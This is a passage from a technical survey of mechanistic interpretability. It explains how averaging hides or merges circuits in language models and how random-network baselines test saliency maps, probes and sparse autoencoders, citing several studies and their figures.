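The sum is over n prompts q. Measuring the effects exactly takes a separate model run for every connection and prompt. Even the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713 connections, so most methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients. Researchers then keep the connections with the highest average effects.

To check the result, they ablate everything outside the circuit, for example with mean ablation, and calculate its faithfulness:

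faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average of L over the prompts, and "nothing" is the model with every connection ablated. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated one.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2023. It has 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others reduce attention to that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

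### Sixteen connections, ten at a time

Suppose a model uses one set of ten connections on half of the prompts in a dataset (kind A) and another set of ten on the other half (kind B), and the two sets share four connections. Suppose also that each connection has an effect of 1 on the prompts where the model uses it and 0 on the rest.

| Connections | Effect on A | Effect on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
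| 4 used by both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 used only by A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 used only by B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A cutoff below 0.5 keeps all 16 connections, although no prompt uses more than ten. A cutoff between 0.5 and 1 keeps only the four shared connections, which aren't enough for any prompt, so no cutoff gives either set of ten.

The 16 connections are an accurate list of what the model uses across the prompts, but they never operate together as a single mechanism. That apparent mechanism is an aggregation artifact. Faithfulness tests won't reveal this, because the circuit contains everything that each kind of prompt needs.

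Averaging can also hide connections. If only 5 per cent of the prompts are of kind B, the six connections used only on those prompts average 0.05, so a cutoff of 0.1 removes them. A connection that helps by 1 on half of the prompts and harms by 1 on the other half averages zero.

### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks. One was addition. In the other, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using each task alone and an equal mixture of the two, keeping the top 5 per cent of connections each time.

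| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's task, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. Yet searching on a mixture of the two tasks gives a single circuit that scores well on both. Of its connections, 28 per cent appear in both of the separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit and 2 per cent in neither. The search mostly combined connections from the two separate circuits rather than finding a mechanism common to both tasks.

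Even prompts for a single task may differ in how the model handles them. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and identified a circuit for each variant. They then tested whether one variant's circuit worked about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit did. Across three models, this held in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. In one model, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that required retrieving the eighth.

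The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because a circuit that transfers in one direction may include the other variant's mechanism plus some extra steps.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group prompts by their patterns of connection scores before averaging, then find one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by running each circuit on the other groups' prompts.

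### The same heads in longer sentences

Earlier work on IOI had found extensive reuse. Nainani and colleagues changed the sentences so that the circuit's supposed method, removing repeated names, should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink, so both names appear twice and neither is left as the answer. A longer version mentions Mary three times. The table shows the average score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one, in the full GPT-2 small model and in the original circuit alone.

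| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test's ablation, which replaced every path outside the circuit with a mean. Only the second "John" still had a path through the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit could not register that "Mary" was repeated too, and it always suppressed "John". In the full model, both names reach those heads.

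They then looked for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses on the longer sentences. Both circuits contained all 26 original heads and all 110 original connections, plus ten new connections for each extra mention of Mary. Some overlap was guaranteed because the team built these circuits by adding to the original one, but separate tests of the model's heads also identified the same heads.

The model did better when the right name came first in the sentence, which didn't fit a single uniform process. Its overall score looked like an average of its scores for the two orders. One early head attended mainly to whichever name came first.

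### A separate circuit for each prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) avoids averaging by tracing a circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts with the components that contribute directly to the answer and works backwards to find what made each attention head attend where it did.

A head's raw attention score from token d to an earlier token s is x_d · Ωx_s, where x_d and x_s are the two tokens' activations and Ω is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k, so the score becomes

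Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Each activation is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so ACC++ can attribute part of the score to each combination of a component and a direction, which Franco and colleagues call a signal. It removes the most influential signals one at a time until the head's attention to token s falls below a threshold, and records the removed signals as connections. It then does the same for the heads that produced those signals. The method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts.

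The team wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, with 15 wordings, two orders for the names and 100 examples of each combination, and traced those that each model answered correctly. They treated each circuit as a set of signals and measured the Jaccard distance between circuits, which is 1 minus the fraction of the two circuits' combined signals that they share. For the two sets of ten connections in the example above, the distance would be 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. They then repeatedly merged the closest groups of circuits to form clusters.

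In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each order of the names, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that matched the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they didn't split cleanly by name order or wording, though they showed some tendency to separate by name order.

Franco and colleagues described each cluster by its medoid, a circuit that, unlike the 16 connections in the example, comes from an actual prompt. They found that many heads received almost the same signals in both medoids for GPT-2 small. But the signals received by head 9 in layer 9, a well-known name mover, pointed in partly opposite directions in the two circuits (a negative cosine similarity).

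When the right name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as the second item in a parallel pair, and the name mover attended to "Kelly" because of that signal. When the right name came first, that signal couldn't identify it, and the name mover relied on more general signals about sentence structure. An averaged circuit that listed only heads would include this name mover for both orders without showing that it relied on different signals in each.

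A language model wrote these descriptions from the texts where each signal was strongest, and the researchers call the descriptions suggestive. In a larger automated test, 63 per cent of GPT-2 small's signals had a description that picked out those texts better than chance, but only 31 per cent of Gemma's did. The two medoids came from prompts with different wordings, so some of their differences may be unrelated to name order. Comparing prompts that differ only in name order would be a cleaner test.

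ACC++ has other limits. It uses a rule of thumb to set the threshold, doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, and defines importance by the effect on attention. However, when the researchers ablated some of the signals, this often affected the model's IOI performance too, while barely changing the activations as a whole.

They repeated the analysis in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same heads and MLPs in all four languages, but with different signals. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and language distance. Four languages give only six pairs, so this is weak evidence.

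Different models may also depend on different types of head. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated groups of heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. IOI accuracy fell most when Xu ablated previous-token heads in Pythia 1B (by 82 percentage points), heads that suppress the repeated name in OLMo 1B (32 points), and name movers in OLMoE (18 points). In the same study, GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57 per cent of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the strong preference Nainani and colleagues measured.

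### Different connections for the same computation

Circuits found on two sets of prompts can look different even if the model does the same thing on both. Suppose either of two connections is enough for a task. An algorithm that removes unnecessary connections one at a time will remove one of them, and the other then becomes essential. Tiny differences between the prompts can decide which one it removes.

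*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested for this with a copying task, in which the model is given a sequence of tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

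The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one frequency band's circuit also improved performance in the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also showed that the activations were interchangeable. The paper calls these misleading differences between circuits "phantom specialization".

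To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. In the copying task, the tests could have missed accuracy advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points. The researchers also didn't look for differences at particular token positions or between features inside a component.

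That last limit matters for the IOI results because Franco and colleagues describe a difference inside a component, where the same head receives different signals. The copying study therefore doesn't contradict their finding, but it shows why clustering circuits isn't enough. A direct test would exchange the signals between matched prompts and check whether the model still gives the right answer.

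The way researchers test a circuit can also hide differences. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, even connections the search rejected. In the copying study, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Counting heads, neurons or signals

Suppose that one head uses one direction for half of the prompts and a second direction for the rest. Comparing circuits by head would show complete overlap between the two kinds of prompt, while comparing them by signal would show none. Finer units are also much more numerous. Franco and colleagues count 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, 10,296 possible connections between them and 658,944 combinations of a connection and a direction. The clusters of IOI circuits became clearer with each finer unit.

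*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of attention heads and MLPs with circuits made of individual MLP neurons, across five models and six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units as the example's circuit. They then measured what share of those units appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 88.6 per cent for heads and MLPs, and 3.9 per cent for individual neurons.

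The study also tested whether a task's circuit was specific to that task. Ablating the heads and MLPs in a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those in another task's circuit. With neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Heads and MLPs recur because almost every task uses them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. SAE latents, tested in Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons.

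If the circuits for two tasks share many heads and MLPs, that is therefore weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since circuits for unrelated tasks share them too. Sharing few neurons is also weak evidence that the mechanisms are separate, because neurons with similar effects may stand in for one another. Overlap also depends on the scoring method. The main results used a gradient-based method. Its circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23 with the circuits a second method found for the same task, less than the 0.56 between its own circuits for two different tasks.

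In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 17 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, posed either as instructions or as worked examples. They looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For capitals, one such head gave words like "cities" with both kinds of prompt. On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73 per cent of these heads.

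The 73 per cent figure depends on a generous definition, which counts a head for a style if at least one of its top ten words describes the task on at least 10 per cent of the prompts. Two styles could share a head that describes the task on only a minority of prompts in each, so the figure doesn't show that individual prompts use the same set of heads.

Yang and colleagues also tested what the heads do by scaling up their average activations from one style of prompt and inserting them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while averages from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not improve it. This is better evidence for a common mechanism, though an inserted and amplified average can have effects that no normal prompt produces.

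In their account, prompts differ mainly in how strongly they activate the shared heads. The heads' outputs were larger on prompts that the model answered correctly, and strengthening them corrected some failures. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sums written in words. It averages the scores of MLP units over sums written in digits, keeps the top 1 per cent of units, and adds up their scores for each sum in words. Accuracy was near zero when this total was low and rose as the total increased. An averaged circuit can thus help predict which individual prompts a model will get right.

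### The noise that averaging removes

A circuit for a single prompt avoids mixing mechanisms, but its scores are noisier. In one test on IOI, Wu and Barez allowed each circuit 1,000 connections. Circuits found from a single prompt recovered, on average, less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on that prompt, while a circuit averaged over the dataset recovered about 65 per cent overall. Wu and Barez attribute the lower recovery to noisy gradients and to scoring connections one by one, which ignores how they work together. Averaging dilutes connections that score highly only occasionally.

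One method is to write several paraphrases of a prompt, find a circuit from each, and keep the one that best reproduces the model's output on the original. On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits chosen this way recovered about 60 per cent of the model's performance with 1.3 per cent of its connections. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about half of the connections to do as well. Averaging scores over the question and its paraphrases did no better than using the question alone, possibly because averaging also lowers the scores of connections that matter only for the original.

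Choosing the best of ten circuits risks selecting one that matches the model's output by luck. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement on a single input is weak evidence that a circuit and a model use the same algorithm, just as two curves can cross at one point and differ everywhere else.

Wu and Barez give some evidence that their method finds more than coincidences. For one IOI prompt, they compared 500-connection circuits found from the prompt itself, from its paraphrases and by averaging over 1,000 prompts. All of these circuits shared 66 connections. In another test, on prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they switched off the gender-related SAE latents found using each circuit. Switching off the latents from the best circuit for a prompt reduced the bias more than three times as much as switching off those from the worst.

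Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the scores vary across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With a common gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

A connection's effect can vary a lot because the connection is essential for half of the prompts and irrelevant to the rest, or because every prompt uses it to a different degree. This spread alone therefore doesn't show whether there are several mechanisms. The distribution of effects is more informative, because two separate peaks would suggest two kinds of prompt.

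Averaging should make such scores fairly precise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean. But a circuit also depends on the cutoff, and small changes in the scores can move connections across it. When Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets, pairs of circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The overlap was 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, which they did for only two of the three tasks.

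The choice of method made an even bigger difference. For one task, two versions of the same gradient method gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes when the data are resampled, and tentatively suggest calling it stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8. A stable circuit could still be a mixture. In the example with 16 connections, every large random sample of prompts would give the same 16.

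### Prompts on which an average circuit fails

The usual measures of faithfulness are also averages. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as the expected similarity between the circuit and the model over a task's examples. With the ratio used in the box experiment, errors on different prompts can cancel out. If the model scores the right name 2 points above the wrong one on each of two prompts, and the circuit scores it 3 points above on one and 1 point above on the other, the circuit gets a perfect faithfulness score even though its margin is off by half on both prompts.

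*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the worst cases instead. It compares a circuit's next-word probabilities with the full model's on each input and examines the inputs where they differ most. It tests three published circuits this way, including the one for IOI. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the results showed that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on certain types of harmless input.

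Searching for the worst cases can also reveal a mechanism that averaging has removed. In the example where only 5 per cent of prompts are of kind B, the circuit keeps the ten connections for kind A and could match the model on the other 95 per cent. The worst cases would then all be of kind B.

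## Comparing results with random baselines

Scores such as explained variance, faithfulness and readability have no natural threshold for success, so researchers use a random baseline to set one. They replace the learned content of a network or dictionary with random values, repeat the whole analysis and compare the results. If the random version looks equally convincing, the original result is not evidence that the network learned anything.

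Suppose a method finds readable features in 90 per cent of networks that have learned a task and in 30 per cent of networks that have learned nothing. Finding readable features in a network then triples the odds that it has learned something. If the method finds them in 90 per cent of both kinds, finding them leaves the odds unchanged. Readable features are then not evidence of learning, though this doesn't show that the features found in a trained network are spurious.

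### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

Comparing results with random baselines became widely known through work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of map on the classifier Inception v3 and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

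"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses two tests. One replaces the network's weights with random values, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

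Plain gradient maps, which measure how much the score changes with each pixel, changed when the weights were randomized. So did GradCAM maps, which use the gradient at the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map with random weights as with learned ones.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value still produced maps with a visible outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised. However, the signs of the values were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains visible because it comes from the photograph. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel has the value 0, so the product is 0 whatever the gradient, and the digit shows up in the map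 of any network.

Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no neural network. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the architecture. In a network with a single convolutional filter, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even a random filter outlines objects. Since the classifier's output should usually depend on the object, a viewer can easily mistake the outline for an explanation of that output.

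The team presented the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". A map that doesn't depend on the weights may still reveal something about the architecture, but it can't help anyone debug what the network has learned.

### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate, 1,000 independent tests yield about 50 positive results by chance.

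*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a harder form. In a simple example, all the weights of the language model BERT were set at random, yet some principal components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Correcting for multiple tests would remove this result, but not results that beat guessing by a wide margin and are still no better than those from a random network.

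The paper therefore proposes comparing the score of the trained network with scores from B random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A comparison with 20 random networks cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, a result is not significant at the 5 per cent level if five or more of the random networks match it.

The paper applied this test to probes trained on activations, using 100 random networks each time.

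| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | BERT | All layers clearly better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Far better | Final layers better |

Random networks do well because they keep much of the information in their input. A random BERT still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a review retains a trace of which words appeared. Words like "awful" are enough to predict many of the labels. The part-of-speech test measures how much training has added, so the layers that failed it may still contain the information, according to the paper.

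In the experiment on places, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. This baseline therefore isolates the layers' contribution, but it doesn't measure how much the model learned about geography overall, because the embeddings are also learned.

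### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
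| Re-randomised | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Learned | Random |
| Step 0 | Random starting values | Random starting values |
| Noise control | New random vector each time a token appears | Learned |

The re-randomised weights had the same mean and variance as the learned weights they replaced. This matters because training changes the scale of the weights, and on several measures the step 0 networks differed more from the trained networks than the re-randomised ones did.

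For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents based on texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new texts activated the latent. The resulting auto-interpretability score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. Explained variance was often similar between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text and changed the dictionary size for another, but the pattern stayed the same. The score was also insensitive to SAE quality. In the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with a small dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed activations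 much worse than the standard one, but its latents scored about the same.

The latents themselves differed between trained and random networks in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on each token. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy stayed low in random networks, but in trained networks it rose in later layers, as it should if later latents represent more abstract properties.

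One latent from layer 28 of a random network responded to the letters "lat" in a web address for the *Los Angeles Times* ("latimes"), in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. Another responded to "Stark" in Starkville and Tony Stark. By contrast, a latent from layer 8 of the trained network responded to phrases about economic development.

Plotting each latent's score against its entropy distinguished the trained network from the random ones, which the average score had not done. Latents that activated on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions in the random networks, but some in the trained network had accurate ones. The average score obscured this difference because simple, single-token latents also score highly.

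Other comparisons have separated trained networks from random ones. As Heap and colleagues note, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random models. A chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to any single token, so a random network can't easily produce it.

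### Why random networks give readable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the input already consists of sparse features and that random layers preserve them. Suppose an input is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W × noise. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so an SAE can find the same features as before.

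Real networks also contain ReLUs and similar functions, which this argument doesn't cover. The researchers therefore passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLUs and trained SAEs on its outputs. The results supported their other explanation, that random layers make activations sparser. The SAEs could describe the outputs with few latents nearly as well when the input was Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features, as when it was sparse data. The researchers don't know which effect matters more in transformers.

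The noise control suggests that consistent token vectors matter a lot. It kept the trained layers but gave a token a different vector each time it appeared, and its latents became unreadable. The fully random networks had no trained layers, but each token always had the same vector. The dictionaries were also big enough to cover the vocabulary. An SAE on the largest model had 64 latents for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions, or 262,144 in total, which is about five for every token in the vocabulary.

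Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't establish that SAEs learn anything extra from trained transformers, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

A random network shows what an SAE finds when there is little to find. The opposite test uses data whose true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and roughly how many were active at once.

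| | Explained variance | TopK: features recovered | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka: features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally frequent | about 67% for the three that failed | 99.9% | Almost none |
| Frequencies vary widely | 71% | 43% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, only 3 of the 3,200 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of BatchTopK's atoms. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it strictly limits how many atoms each activation can use, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

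This test is demanding because in only 100 dimensions, 19 other features of strength 1 cause interference of about 0.44, compared with 0.07 for 20 features in the earlier 4,096-dimensional example. However, TopK recovered the features almost perfectly when they were equally frequent, so interference alone doesn't explain the other failures.

When features varied in frequency, the SAEs recovered mainly the most frequent ones. The frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With this distribution, the most frequent 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 59 per cent of all feature activity, so an SAE can greatly reduce its error by learning those few and using its other latents to approximate the rest. Explained variance weights each feature by its contribution to activations, while the recovery rate counts all features equally.

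The features in this test occurred independently, unlike those in language. The researchers also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated. TopK again did best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.644 between each true feature and the closest atom. BatchTopK reached only 0.322, although it explained 80 per cent of the variance. Raising the number of active latents from 20 to 100 improved recovery for every design, which fits the earlier evidence that setting L0 too low blends features.

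### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines there. Heap and colleagues had randomised the network. This team kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn, in three ways:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms keep their random starting directions, while the encoder learns when to use them.
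- Soft-frozen decoder: each atom can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that determine when latents activate stay random, while the thresholds and atoms are learned.

They trained each variant on 500 million tokens and compared it with an ordinary SAE on four measures: explained variance, an auto-interpretability score, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best distinguishes texts with some property, such as being a positive review, from texts without it. Its score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses that latent, and guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing swaps selected latents between two prompts. For example, it might move latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. Its score averages success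 at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. All results except the auto-interpretability scores are averages over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
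| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and editing, but it uses the best baseline for each measure. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on all three measures. With JumpReLU, the fully frozen variants explained about 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE.

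The researchers also tested these differences for statistical significance across three layers in two models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good, so "match" is too strong a word for most of these comparisons.

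### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The soft-frozen SAE comes closest to the trained one, but its atoms can contain a lot of learned content. An atom of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction r can be written as

0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction at right angles to r. The lengths work out because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training is free to choose u. If u is a direction that the network uses, the atom has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 (1/√2304).

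An SAE with 73,728 atoms can do slightly better because it can use whichever atom starts closest to the feature. That atom's starting similarity is typically about 0.09, and it can reach about 0.67, which is close to the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose accepted as a match between latents in different SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a randomly chosen feature lying close to any atom is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an atom that points in exactly the same direction as the feature, but an atom could still have a similarity of 0.6 to it.

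Their experiment with stricter limits helps show how much the atoms' movement matters. The table adds results for completely frozen atoms with the same kind of random start.

| Lowest permitted similarity to the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
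| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

A learned component of at most 0.31 closed 62 per cent of the gap in explained variance between frozen and trained atoms, and 75 per cent of the gap in editing. The researchers emphasise how little the downstream scores fall as the limit tightens. The scores fall more when the atoms can't move at all, which suggests that small learned movements produce much of the gain from training.

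Ordinary SAEs seem to work similarly early in training. After a tenth of its training steps, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its atoms still had a similarity of about 0.8 to their random initializations. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore more like an SAE that stopped training early than a random dictionary.

Freezing the decoder also lets the encoder keep learning. The auto-interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. A high score from an SAE with random atoms therefore shows that its encoder learned useful patterns of activity, not that random patterns are readable. Freezing the encoder is a better test of these two scores. In the SAE with a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged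 0.90.

### What the comparisons imply about the scores

The frozen baselines still show that common scores should be compared with a better baseline than guessing. In probing, latents with random encoder directions reached 0.638. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, at least one is likely to correlate with the property. The trained SAE's score of 0.721 is 0.221 above guessing (0.5) but only 0.083 above the random latents.

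The editing score needs the same care, because an edit that changes nothing should average 0.5, with 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others. In layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one failed baseline explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. The trained SAEs in that layer scored about 0.53. Most baselines there came within a few hundredths of the trained SAEs, but this means little because the failed one did too. The test is more informative in Gemma's layer 12, where the trained SAE scored 0.720 and the frozen decoder scored much closer to 0.5.

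Explained variance separated trained from frozen SAEs in every comparison, but experiments on artificial data showed that an SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong atoms. A high value therefore helps rule out a random dictionary but is weak evidence that a dictionary is correct.

A highly interpretable SAE isn't necessarily useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their auto-interpretability scores with how well their latents steered the models. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so in about 65 per cent of pairs of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better. When the researchers used only the latents with the largest effects on the model's next-token probabilities, steering improved but the correlation fell to about zero.

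Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They don't claim to have confirmed why near-random dictionaries work so well, and they didn't test related methods such as transcoders. A transcoder has a dictionary like an SAE's, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations from themselves.

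Three members of the team later compared the two methods on a real language model with known components. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. Each MLP's output is then a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of sum an SAE assumes. The average similarity to the true vectors was 0.465 for the SAE's atoms and 0.709 for the transcoder's. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with other designs.

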